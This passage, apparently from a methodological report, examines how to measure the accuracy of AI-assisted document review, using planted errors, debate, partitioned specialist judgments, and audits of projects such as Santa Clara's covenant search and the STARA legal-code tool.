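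Extra alertness is useful to an organisation that wants fewer misses. Wolfe and colleagues once tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. They interrupted the search with bursts of common targets and told people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

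Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the task instead, and again people found more of the real ones. In one of their experiments, the detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. But when people searched for the letters T and O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. This is a serious problem for new work, where there are no past errors to help decide what to plant. A checker can plant a wide variety of errors based on those from the pilot, but may still train reviewers to look for the wrong things.

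Chen and Howe compared planting with double review at an equal workload. In double review, two people searched each image for simulated tumours and a third settled disagreements. In the planting condition, each person worked alone on half as many images, plus enough planted ones to raise the share containing a tumour from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve people's ability to distinguish images with tumours from those without. Planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring how well reviewers perform than for replacing a second reviewer.

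### When an item is beyond one reviewer

Even attentive reviewers miss errors they don't know enough to recognise. For example, few people could judge every part of an AI-written study that combined genetics, statistics and tax law. Several methods can make such work easier to check, or allow us to learn something from reviewers who understand only part of it.

The oldest approach is to **split the work into parts** that people can judge. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a simple theoretical example of why this can help. A judge who reads only the final answer to a problem can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, however detailed the judge's instructions are. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning makes it possible to tell the solutions apart. In practice, the fact-by-fact check of medical notes described earlier, which used AI judges, separated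 notes with omissions from intact ones much better than a single score for the whole note did.

The main objection is that a report can be wrong even when each part is right, for example if one chapter measures income before tax and another after tax. Reviewers can also check the connections between parts, but a report with 20 parts already has 190 pairs. In practice, someone has to list the definitions, figures and assumptions that several parts share, and check that each part uses them consistently.

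AI-written critiques point the reviewer to possible faults without splitting the item into parts. Confirming that a calculation is wrong takes much less time than searching a paper for mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

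These results show what AI critics can find, but not how much they help people. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and pooling critiques from many systems also pools their false alarms, which a reviewer has to read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, five of the scientists' complaints were about invented, inaccurate or mismatched quotations. In one case, the AI misquoted a paper and then criticised it for the misquotation. A text search can catch invented quotations, so it makes sense to require every critique to quote the passage it disputes and to discard any whose quotation isn't in the paper.

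An AI critique may also sway the people who read it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the closer agreement could be chance, but if a shared critique does pull opinions together, four reviewers who agree provide little more evidence than one. Reviewers can limit this effect by recording their own judgement before they read the critique. All four found the task easier than writing a full review, which is a benefit to weigh against the risk.

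In a **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points in dispute. For example, if one system argues that two provisions of a legal code conflict and the other argues that they don't, a lawyer can read the passages the systems quote without knowing the rest of the code.

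In a debate, the more persuasive side may win even if it is wrong. An organisation can measure how often this happens by running debates on questions with known answers, and then correct for the judge's errors as it would for any other reviewer's. Mistakes that neither side notices are harder to deal with, and the evidence that leading models share many of their errors suggests that such mistakes won't be rare. Debate is also poorly suited to checking claims that something is absent, such as a claim that a legal code contains no conflicts, because quoting passages from the code can't prove it.

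### Specialists who can only say "not mine"

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgments that rule out wrong answers in this way, even when no single person knows the right one.

Suppose an AI assigns each patient's illness to one of four medical fields. For each case, the checkers choose one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" supplies the right answer. A "no" rules out one of the three wrong answers, each with equal probability. If the AI's answer is wrong, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that the specialist has ruled out that very answer, so each error found this way represents three. With K options,

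accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of "no" answers that rule out the AI's answer.

If the specialists say "no" in 300 cases and rule out the AI's answer in 20 of them, the estimated number of errors is 3 × 20 = 60, and the accuracy is 80%.

A "no" contains less information than a right answer, so the checkers need more "no" answers than right answers to be equally precise. With K options, they need 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many, which is 3.5 times in this example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would be 71 times.

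Yin and colleagues tested the method on collections with known answers. For medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, they estimated an AI model's accuracy at 70.4% from ordinary labels, 68.8% from "no" answers alone, and 69.7% from both. Combining the two reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 percentage points. The method did badly on 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the model was right about a fifth of the time. The estimate from "no" answers alone was 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points.

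The researchers simulated the specialists in these tests by generating their answers from the known labels, so the specialists never made a mistake. The formula magnifies mistakes. If each of the four specialists failed to recognise one in ten of the cases in their own field, some of their "no" answers would rule out the right answer, and an AI with a true error rate of 20% would appear to have one of 27%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling noisy or biased answers, but a checker would first have to find out how often the specialists are wrong, for instance by planting cases with a known diagnosis.

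The method also requires a fixed list of options with one right answer. Yin and colleagues reply that some open-ended problems can be put in that form. For example, when a large software service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether theirs is at fault, even if nobody understands the whole system. A research report with several unrelated mistakes is much harder to fit into such a list.

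## What have checks of bulk document reading found?

Santa Clara County used AI to search its deeds for racial covenants. The project was careful, but it did not estimate how many covenants the AI missed in the archive. Other projects that used AI to read documents in bulk have measured how much the AI missed, though often from very few human judgments.

### The Santa Clara deeds

California's 2021 law requires all 58 counties to find and redact unlawful restrictions in their property records, and to keep an unredacted copy of each original record. Before that, homeowners had to apply for a redaction, and Santa Clara received only a handful of requests. A county lawyer must review every redaction. But the law protects counties from liability if they overlook a covenant or redact a lawful clause, so they have little legal reason to measure either error.

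In late 2022, two Santa Clara County staff members read 89,000 of the county's 84 million pages and found about 400 racial covenants. Los Angeles County hired a private firm to do its search for $8 million over seven years. Santa Clara worked with researchers at Stanford, who trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on pages that people had labelled. Software converts each scanned page to text, the model classifies the text as containing a racial covenant or not, and another program highlights the clause for county staff and lawyers.

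In 2025, Surani and colleagues reported that the system had read 5.2 million pages and found about 7,500 deeds with covenants. Their 2026 journal version raised the totals to 7.2 million pages and about 8,600 deeds. Running the model cost $356. By the time of the journal version, lawyers had confirmed more than 5,200 of the covenants.

The researchers tested the model on 739 labelled pages kept out of its training. It wrongly flagged none (100% precision) and found 99.4% of the covenants (recall). The published 95% intervals are 99.5% to 100% for precision and 98.4% to 99.7% for recall. But about seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand pages in the archive.

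That difference makes the perfect precision almost uninformative. Only about 220 of the test pages had no covenant. By the rule of three, a model that flags none of 220 such pages could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 1.4%. On 7.2 million pages, that rate would produce about 98,000 false alarms, and only about 8% of flagged pages would contain a covenant.

The researchers therefore needed to check the real output. Their spot-check found false alarms in deeds from the 1960s and 1970s, whereas the Santa Clara test pages all predated the 1940s. Some of these later deeds contained "fair housing" clauses that banned racial discrimination. More than 90% of the later false alarms had a confidence score below 75%, and no known covenant did, so the researchers dropped everything below that score, along with any clause containing the phrase "fair housing". They then drew 200 of the remaining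 flagged items at random and found two errors. That puts precision at 99%, with an interval of 96.4% to 99.7%, and the lawyers' review should catch most of the remaining false alarms.

Recall is much less certain. If it really is 99.4%, the model missed only about 50 covenants, but the test may overstate recall, as planted examples can when they are too easy. The researchers chose most of the labelled pages by searching for racial terms that almost certainly signal a covenant, and later added pages that earlier versions of the model had flagged. The test therefore consists largely of covenants that a keyword search or a similar model could find. A plain keyword search scored 97.1% recall on the same pages.

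The hardest covenants to detect may not mention race at all. Surani and colleagues cite a Detroit covenant against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality", which Michigan's highest court accepted as barring African Americans. They also suspect that a few oddly worded covenants scored below the 75% cut-off. The county could look for these with little effort by reading a separate sample of the low-scoring pages.

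The lawyers' review covers only flagged deeds, so it can't show how many covenants the model missed. The researchers checked some unflagged pages while building the training set, but they don't say how many covenants they found there. An elusion test requires a random sample of the pages that the final system didn't flag, and the researchers don't report one.

The county could have afforded such a test. To show that recall is at least 90%, it would have to rule out about 950 or more misses among 7.19 million unflagged pages. It could do this by reading a random sample of about 22,800 of those pages and finding no covenants. At the researchers' estimate of a minute per page, one person could read the sample in 380 hours, for about $6,000 at California's 2024 minimum wage. The two staff members in the pilot read nearly four times as many pages. If recall really is 99.4%, the sample would have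 about an 85% chance of containing no covenants.

In the pilot, the staff found about 4.5 covenants per thousand pages, while the model found 1.2 per thousand across the archive. If the pilot pages were typical, the archive would contain about 32,000 covenants, and the model would have found only about a quarter of them. More likely, the staff read deeds from decades when covenants were common. The county could check this by running the model on the same 89,000 pages. If it found 396 of the 400 covenants, the interval for its recall would be 97.5% to 99.7%. This would be a fairer test than the labelled pages, because people read every page in the pilot, not only those that a search picked out. It would also check the staff's work, since the model has found covenants that earlier reviewers overlooked.

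Even if the system had found every racial covenant on these pages, the county's task would not be complete. The system left out deeds from before 1902, which are handwritten, and records from after 1980, which contain Social Security numbers. It also searched only for racial restrictions, but the law also covers those based on religion, age, family status and much else. Surani and colleagues think the years they covered contain the vast majority of the county's racial covenants, which is plausible, but nobody has sampled the other 77 million pages.

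### An audit that cut a count by more than half

A random sample from the whole collection avoids the main gap in the Santa Clara checks because it includes items that the AI rejected. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) used such a sample to check an AI-built survey of research papers. The survey examined how often published decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple questions, rely on personal data that privacy laws regulate.

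The AI narrowed 19,405 records in stages to 2,329 pairs. Each pair linked an input used in a model, such as a diagnosis, to a law that the AI confidently judged to cover that input. A person then checked 1,000 of the original records, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's labels.

| What the AI decided | Share of its positive decisions that the reviewer accepted |
|---|---|
| The paper is about decision trees | 94.1% |
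| It belongs to the stated industry | 92.3% |
| Its abstract names genuine model inputs | 76.0% |
| The input belongs to the stated category of data | 80.0% |
| The law covers the input, with high confidence | 78.6% |

A pair counts as correct only if all five decisions are right, so five rates that each look tolerable multiply to 0.415. Veskoukis and Kalles therefore reduced the count from 2,329 to about 967.

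The 0.415 multiplier has no published interval, and it is less certain than a sample of 1,000 suggests, because most of the records dropped out at the early stages. Judging by the published weights, the 76.0% comes from only about 25 papers, of which the reviewer accepted 19, and its interval runs from 55% to 91%. Combining the uncertainty from all five stages gives a rough interval of 0.32 to 0.54 for the multiplier, or about 740 to 1,260 pairs. The true interval is probably wider, because many of the pairs come from the same few papers.

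Multiplying the rates may also lower the estimate too much. For example, the AI could file a hospital study under insurance and still be right that a privacy law covers the patient's diagnosis. A simpler check would have been to draw 300 of the final 2,329 pairs and ask whether each was correct. That would have given the same kind of estimate to within about five percentage points, without assuming how errors at different stages combine.

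Only the sample from the start could measure misses. At the first stage, about 5 of the 580 rejected records in the sample, or 0.85%, were relevant. The interval is roughly 0.3% to 2%, or between 30 and 220 of the 11,016 records that the AI rejected. The stage that looked for genuine model inputs did much worse. It found about 19 of the 26 papers that had them, or 73%, with an interval of 52% to 88%. The 0.415 corrects for false entries but not for missed ones, so Veskoukis and Kalles rightly describe their results as lower bounds.

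### Redacting race from police reports

In 2022, California passed a law that requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program they had developed to remove these details. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The missed items here are words the program should have removed but left in.

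The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. Their main results come from 1,067 of these, which had narratives of at least 250 words and nothing already blacked out. A report failed if any name or other forbidden detail remained. GPT-5.5 searched each redacted narrative for such details, and the researchers used design-based supervised learning to correct its verdicts with human marks. They found that 3.3% of the reports failed the state's rule and 6.7% failed bc2's own stricter rule, which also covers locations.

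They published no intervals for these rates. If every corrected verdict were right, sampling error alone would give intervals of about 2.4% to 4.6% for the first rate and 5.3% to 8.4% for the second. But the correction depends on one person's review of 103 reports. The sample was soundly designed, since it was random and included reports that GPT-5.5 had passed. However, 78 of the reports were short ones that could not be among the 1,067. On average, about ten of the 25 long reports would also have had nothing blacked out. Even if the reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5 on all ten, GPT-5.5 could still be wrong about as many as a quarter of long reports with nothing blacked out.

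The 3.3% could be too high because GPT-5.5 counted some details that bc2 was never meant to remove, such as a person's height or the name of a county. It could also be too low because the researchers improved bc2's instructions by studying its mistakes on the same reports they used to measure the improvement. Failures under the stricter rule fell from 30.0% to 6.7%, and Walia and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure may be too low for this reason. Testing bc2 on new reports would show the size of any underestimate.

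Reports from prosecutors' offices gave a much lower rate of incomplete redaction, 0.698%, but it is based on about a thousand complaints from users rather than a random audit. The figure also appears to include 93,091 referrals from Los Angeles in the denominator, although that office didn't say how many redactions had failed. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Rates also vary widely between offices that use the same software. Contra Costa reported incomplete redactions in 3.8% of the cases that bc2 processed, and San Luis Obispo in 0.02%. The documents themselves may differ, but such a large gap suggests that some offices look for missed details, or record them, far more diligently than others.

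Walia and colleagues also asked whether following the state's rule actually hides a person's race. They had a statistical model predict from clues in each report whether the arrested person was non-White. Given one non-White and one White person from the same county, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the model picked out the non-White person 82% of the time using all the clues. This fell to 70% without the clues that the state requires prosecutors to remove, and to 63% without the other clues that bc2 targets as well, such as street names. A program can therefore remove everything the state requires and still fall well short of the law's purpose of hiding race.

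### An AI-screened literature review

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Claude Opus 5.5 screened titles and abstracts, made most of the decisions on full texts and extracted the findings. Kadam then reviewed its decisions. An engineer who was not an author also made their own decisions on random samples, without seeing the AI's answers.

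The engineer agreed with the AI on 91.4% of 322 titles and abstracts (interval about 88% to 94%) and 80.1% of 186 full texts (about 74% to 85%). The samples included papers that the AI had rejected, so the check also measured how often the AI rejected papers it should have kept. Of 53 papers that the engineer would have kept at the first stage, the AI had excluded two, or 3.8%. The interval for that rate is wide, from 0.5% to 13%, because the sample was so small.

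Because both people reviewed the same AI's work, the study also offers a rare comparison between blind and ordinary review.

| AI's decisions | Changed by the author | Disputed by the blind engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | None | 8.6% of 322 |
| Full texts | 1.7% of 644 inclusions, no exclusions | 19.9% of 186 decisions |
| Extracted findings | 0.4% of 920 entries | 20.9% of the directions of effect in a sample of 139 entries |

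Not all of the engineer's disagreements were AI errors. Some were borderline cases, and the engineer may have misread the criteria or the papers. But the author changed almost nothing, as one would expect if people tend to accept an answer already in front of them. An organisation that reported only the author's corrections would have claimed an error rate well under 2%.

Kadam used the engineer's results to estimate how much the errors could affect the review's findings. About 76% of the techniques in the review reportedly improved the aspect of code quality they targeted. If the AI had misread the direction of effect as often as the engineer disagreed with it, the true share could be from 55% to 82%, so the main conclusion still holds but is much less precise.

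The review probably lost more studies before the AI made any decision. To test the database search, Kadam looked through papers from 21 journals and conferences. The search had found 55 of the relevant ones and missed 16, so its recall was about 77%, with an interval of 66% to 87%. Following citations recovered some of the missing studies. Kadam also excluded 687 (39%) of the 1,777 reports that had seemed worth reading because he couldn't obtain their full text. That share is ten times the AI's rate of wrongful exclusion, though nobody knows how many of the 687 belonged in the review.

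### Police video that nobody watched

American police record millions of hours of body-camera video, and people never watch the vast majority of it, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). A study of the New York Police Department tested whether AI could help reviewers find stops that officers had failed to document. *AI for Research* explains that software transcribes the audio, and models learn from thousands of transcripts paired with expert judgements, some by retired judges.

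AI models recognised stops with over 80% accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the encounters were stops.

A second, more useful result is that, with the models' help, reviewers could uncover more than half of the undocumented stops that manual audits had identified. This is an estimate of recall, and its precision depends on how many stops the audits had identified. If reviewers recovered 26 of 50, the interval would be 37% to 66%, but if they recovered 260 of 500, it would be 48% to 56%. The estimate excludes any stops that the auditors missed.

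The models worked from language alone, so they could not detect anything that happened in silence. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models that analyse the footage itself failed in one case out of four to identify basic details, such as whether an officer handcuffed someone or drew a gun.

### Comparing the checks

The table shows only the human checks, because those are what the error estimates ultimately depend on.

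| Project | What people checked | Who checked | Did they check what the AI left out? | Main thing left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara deeds (Surani and colleagues) | 200 flagged items at random, and each flagged deed before redaction | Researchers and county lawyers | Not in the final run | Recall in the archive |
| Research papers (Veskoukis and Kalles) | 1,000 of 19,405 records | One person, blind to the AI's labels | Yes | Model inputs that a paper names only outside its abstract |
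| Police reports (Walia and colleagues) | 103 of 4,879 reports | One person | Yes, but in very few reports of the relevant kind | How often bc2 removed words it should have kept |
| Literature review (Kadam) | 322 abstracts, 186 full texts and 139 extracted entries | An outside engineer, blind to the AI's decisions | Yes | The 687 reports without a full text |
| New York police stops (University of Michigan) | Footage covered by manual audits | Auditors | Yes | Stops that the auditors missed |

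Three of these projects each relied on one person's checks for their error rates. Nobody measured how many errors those people overlooked, so none of the intervals above allow for them. A second person marking even 50 of the same items would have given some idea of how many were missed. Competent readers can disagree a great deal, as they did in the Redgrave review.

The projects also used human effort differently. Santa Clara's lawyers have read thousands of flagged deeds, as the law requires, but learned almost nothing about recall. Veskoukis and Kalles had someone check only 1,000 records and learned about both false positives and misses, though too few of those records remained at the later stages. They could have kept this sample of the whole collection and added a few hundred records from those stages.

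Even a good sample of the documents an AI read and didn't flag leaves out the documents it never read. The deeds system left out more than nine tenths of the county's pages, the survey of decision trees covered only abstracts, and Kadam's review excluded reports whose full text was unavailable. To estimate how many unlawful clauses remain in its records, Santa Clara would have to sample from all 84 million pages, including the handwritten ones.

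## What have checks of comparison tools found?

In the projects above, a person could check most of the AI's decisions by reading one document. Tools that compare laws, documents or claims are harder to check. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the collection, so 100 documents make 4,950 pairs, and the legal code of 10,000 provisions mentioned earlier makes nearly 50 million. Hardly any of these pairs will contain a conflict. If 500 of the 50 million do, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A lawyer can check a reported conflict by reading the two provisions side by side, but if the tool reports no conflicts for a provision, the lawyer has no particular second provision to compare it with.

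AI models also seem to lose accuracy faster at comparing documents as the collection grows. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, trained a small model on each of 22 tasks and tested it on collections of about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On tasks that take a single pass through the documents, such as finding the passage that answers a question, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. On tasks that mostly involve comparing documents, such as finding every pair of contradictory claims, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51. Larger models would probably do better, but a good score on a small collection is weak evidence that a model will do well on a large one.

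A small test can mislead even if the tool works equally well on every pair. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) examines software that decides which American patents belong to the same inventor. In a toy experiment on data with known answers, only 52% of the links made by a matching algorithm were right, but tests on small samples usually put that figure close to 100%. The patent software also scored close to 100% on small test sets but was less accurate on the full database.

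Testing on a random sample of inventors can inflate measured precision, because the sample keeps a much smaller share of the wrong links than of the right ones. Suppose the software makes 5,200 right links and 4,800 wrong ones, a true precision of 52%, and a tester picks 1% of the inventors at random, with all their patents. A right link joins two patents by one inventor, so about 52 of the right links stay in the test. A wrong link joins patents by two different inventors and stays only if the tester picks both, a chance of about one in 10,000. On average, 0.48 of the 4,800 wrong links remain, and the measured precision is 52 ÷ 52.48, or 99%.

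A better method is to sample single items and compare each with the whole collection. Binette and colleagues had two staff members do this for 100 inventors, searching the full database for patents that the software had wrongly included in each inventor's record or left out. They started from the software's answer and kept it unless they found an error, so the estimates of its accuracy may be slightly too high.

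### Contradictions in Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to estimate how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. The researchers drew 700 facts at random and had CLAIRE, an AI system that runs a series of searches, look for passages elsewhere in the encyclopedia that contradicted each one. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%). In one contradiction from their wider collection, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the birth date in Costa's own article made him 34.

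The sample size came from a standard formula, which called for 664 facts to estimate the rate of inconsistency to within five percentage points if half of all facts were inconsistent. The margin shrinks when the rate is low, so at the rate here, near 3%, it was 1.7 points. A five-point margin would have been useless at that rate. Narrowing the margin to half a point would have taken about 8,500 facts.

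The 3.3% is a lower bound, because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the 656 facts it didn't flag. Semnani and colleagues also tested CLAIRE on several hundred facts that people had labelled. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact, it rated the inconsistent one as more suspect 75.1% of the time. The published scores imply that it caught about 86% of the inconsistent facts and wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent ones. The true rate in the random sample would be about 3.8% if CLAIRE also caught 86% of the inconsistent facts there, or 6.6% if it caught only half.

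The 86% is probably too high. The labelled facts had already passed a simpler AI filter that searched for contradicting passages. The people who labelled them worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, so they would have labelled a fact consistent if CLAIRE couldn't find the passage that contradicted it. They read an average of 21 passages for each fact they labelled consistent, which is thorough but far from the whole encyclopedia.

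The verdict in some disputed cases depends on the review standard. One Wikipedia article equates a five-cent subway fare in 1904 with $2 in 2023, and another equates it with $1.70. The annotators did not count this as a contradiction, because the first article might have rounded.

### Filters that decide which pairs to compare

A sample of 700 facts can show how common contradictions are, but an editor who wants to fix them has to search the whole collection. To keep the computation manageable, most tools discard the pairs that seem least likely to contradict each other before a capable model reads any, so they miss any contradictions among the discarded pairs.

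In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) searched for US Supreme Court decisions that overruled earlier ones. An AI model turned summaries of 3,299 cases into short legal claims, which formed more than 25 million pairs. They grouped the pairs by similarity in meaning, drew 1,000 pairs from most groups, and had an AI judge mark contradictions. Of the contradictions it found, 95% had similarity scores between about 0.70 and 0.95. The judge therefore read only the 199,203 pairs in that range, and marked 1,946 (0.98%) as contradictions.

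The 95% is not the tool's recall, because Putta and colleagues took equally large samples from groups of different sizes and don't describe any weighting for this. If a group contains 10 million pairs and a sample of 1,000 reveals no contradictions, the group could still contain up to 30,000 by the rule of three. Even one contradiction in every 10,000 discarded pairs would mean about 2,500 missed contradictions, more than the search found.

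The reported contradictions were also less reliable than the rest of the data. Human checkers accepted 44 of 59 claims the system had labelled as overruled, compared with 353 of 384 it had labelled as supported. The checkers also rejected claims for being unclear, so not every rejection means the system was wrong about the law.

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) looked for website privacy policies that make a promise in one place and describe a practice that undermines it in another. For example, a policy might say "we do not sell your personal information" but also describe disclosures to advertising partners. The policies of 123 companies contained 95,585 pairs of a promise and a practice. Successive filters reduced these to 263, and a panel of three AI models confirmed 25 of them as contradictions.

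One filter discarded pairs whose wording differed too much. In a later run with different models, Brackin also sent those pairs to the panel, which confirmed them at a rate of the same order as the others. The share of companies with at least one contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. Another filter discarded practices that looked like standard exceptions, such as sharing data with the user's consent. The panel had reviewed 30 such pairs from an earlier version of the process and confirmed 8 (27%), compared with 9.5% of the pairs that passed every filter.

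No human expert has checked the panel's verdicts, so the panel may have reported contradictions in the discarded pairs where there are none. People could check this by reading a random sample of the pairs discarded at each stage, as in an elusion test. Sampling by stage would also show which filter discards the most real contradictions.

### Surveys of whole legal codes

Lawyers can avoid most pairwise comparisons by listing every provision of one kind and comparing only those. San Francisco did this for reports that its laws require city departments to write. STARA, an AI system built at Stanford, searched 16 million words of city law and listed 528 required reports. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the city attorney's office then consulted the departments and proposed deleting or merging 36% of the requirements that the city could amend. The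 city attorney called it "likely a project we would never have undertaken" without STARA.

Recall matters most because nobody will compare a provision that is missing from the list. STARA splits a legal code into passages of about 1,000 words and adds to each the headings, definitions and opening phrases needed to understand it. A keyword filter usually picks out several thousand candidates, and a language model then decides whether each fits the user's description. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues tested the system on three tasks for which people had already compiled lists.

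| Task | Provisions or bodies on the human list | New ones found by STARA | Recall on the human list | Correct in a random sample of 50 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 48 |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 49 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 100% | 47 |

The people who compiled the human lists knew they were incomplete. Justice Department lawyers spent two years in the 1980s trying to count federal crimes and ended up with an estimate of about 3,000. STARA found nearly four times as many new sections of law with reporting duties as the official annual list of reports to Congress contained.

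The precision figures rest on few checks. For the reports, 48 of the 50 hits checked were correct, which is 96%, with a confidence interval of about 86% to 99.5%. Between about 33 and 934 of the 6,814 sections that STARA listed could therefore be wrong. Most of the errors are probably among the new sections, since people had already put the others on an official list. If all 934 errors were among the new sections, 17% of those sections would be wrong.

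The error rate among the new crimes is even less certain. They make up about a quarter of STARA's list, so a random sample of 50 entries would contain about 13 of them. If the one error in the sample was among those 13, the share of wrong entries among the 514 new crimes could be anywhere from 0.2% to 36%. A separate sample of 200 new crimes would have been far more informative than 50 entries from the whole list.

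The first version of the paper reported 2,305 criminal provisions, but some were duplicates, and the corrected total is 1,983. Even a perfect precision score would not have revealed this mistake, because every copy of a real crime counts as a correct hit.

### Why the recall may be too high

The 99.5% covers only sections that people had already found, which may be easier to find than the rest. The list of federal crimes came from searches for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA also uses keywords to choose candidates. Both methods could miss a crime with unusual wording. Surani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that because STARA uses some of the same techniques as human researchers, "such as keyword filters, the false negatives may be correlated". They still consider the figures a useful comparison with earlier human efforts.

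The test could greatly overstate recall. If about 6,540 of the sections STARA listed are correct and its recall really is 99.5%, it missed only about 33. But if another 2,000 sections impose reporting duties in words that neither STARA nor the official list's compilers recognised, recall is about 76%, and the test would still give 99.5%.

Two results from the same study suggest that known items are easier to find. Two city employees spent about two hours searching part of San Francisco's code for commissions. They found 21 and 30 of the 35 known ones (60% and 86%), but only between 1 and 8 of the 24 possible new ones. Some of those 24 may not be real commissions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. When the researchers removed nearly all of STARA's special features, it still found 99.0% of the known crimes, although its precision fell from 98% to 58%. Finding known crimes is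 therefore a weak test of whether a tool can find provisions that are hard to find.

The scoring was generous in two other ways. For the reports, STARA got credit for a section if it flagged anything in it, but the official list has 5,778 reports in 1,449 sections. STARA could have found only one report per section, about a quarter of the total, and still scored 100%. The researchers also reviewed STARA's apparent misses and removed any that were repealed, irrelevant or errors in the human list. This was reasonable, but they didn't review the matches the same way, so the corrections could only raise the score.

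A random sample of unflagged sections would avoid most of these problems, and it would take surprisingly little work. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) puts the US Code at more than 54,000 sections, so STARA left roughly 47,000 unflagged. If lawyers read about 200 of these at random and found no reporting duties, they could conclude that recall was at least 90%. If recall is really 99.5%, the chance of finding none in such a sample is about 87%. Surani and colleagues don't report such a test.

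The researchers did investigate one claim of absence. STARA identified 1,119 reports that a recent law requires agencies to make public, but only 42 were on the government's website and 98 in the Congressional Record. The researchers searched elsewhere online for a random sample of 55 reports missing from both, and found 12. A report's absence from both collections therefore didn't always mean it was unavailable, though the researchers didn't find the other 43.

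### Fifty states' unemployment laws

A later test, LaborBench, is based on tables that about half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling. The tables run to 200 pages and show how the states' unemployment insurance laws differ. Hariri and Ho converted the tables into questions, such as whether a given state lets people have income tax withheld from their benefits. They gave five language models a search tool and a collection of state laws. The best combination matched the lawyers' tables on 72% of the yes-or-no questions.

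*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. Precision and recall here refer to "yes" answers.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the reference answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

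STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the lawyers' tables implied "no". The researchers read the law in each case and concluded that STARA was right in 135. For example, the lawyers had found ten states with programs that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits, and STARA found nine of those and five more. For Michigan, the tables lacked nine provisions relevant to just 31 questions. Many of the omissions concerned the conditions for excusing people from repaying excess benefits, so the tables could mislead anyone who used them to work out who has to repay.

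The lawyers may have overlooked these provisions because states use different words for the same idea, or put the relevant text in definitions and cross-references. About 8% of the reference answers were wrong, which made STARA's error rate look twice as high as the corrected figure. The lawyers' work was a poor standard for judging a tool that could read more than they could.

The corrected score also has weaknesses. The researchers saw STARA's reasons and citations when they reviewed its answers, much as Redgrave's expert did, and one of them had helped develop STARA. Yes-or-no questions about statutes leave less room for persuasion than judgements of relevance, but some cases were debatable. For example, STARA reported a Michigan rule for calculating benefits that is still in the state's code but applies only to claims from before October 2000. The researchers counted this as an error,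 although the question didn't specify whether to include expired rules.

They also did not check the questions on which STARA and the lawyers agreed. Based on the published rates, both answered "no" to roughly 800 questions. If STARA and the lawyers missed provisions independently, about 20 of those shared answers would be wrong, which would lower STARA's accuracy by about one percentage point. The number could be much larger if unusual wording caused both to miss the same provisions. Reading the law for a random 100 of the 800 would give a rough estimate of how many are wrong.

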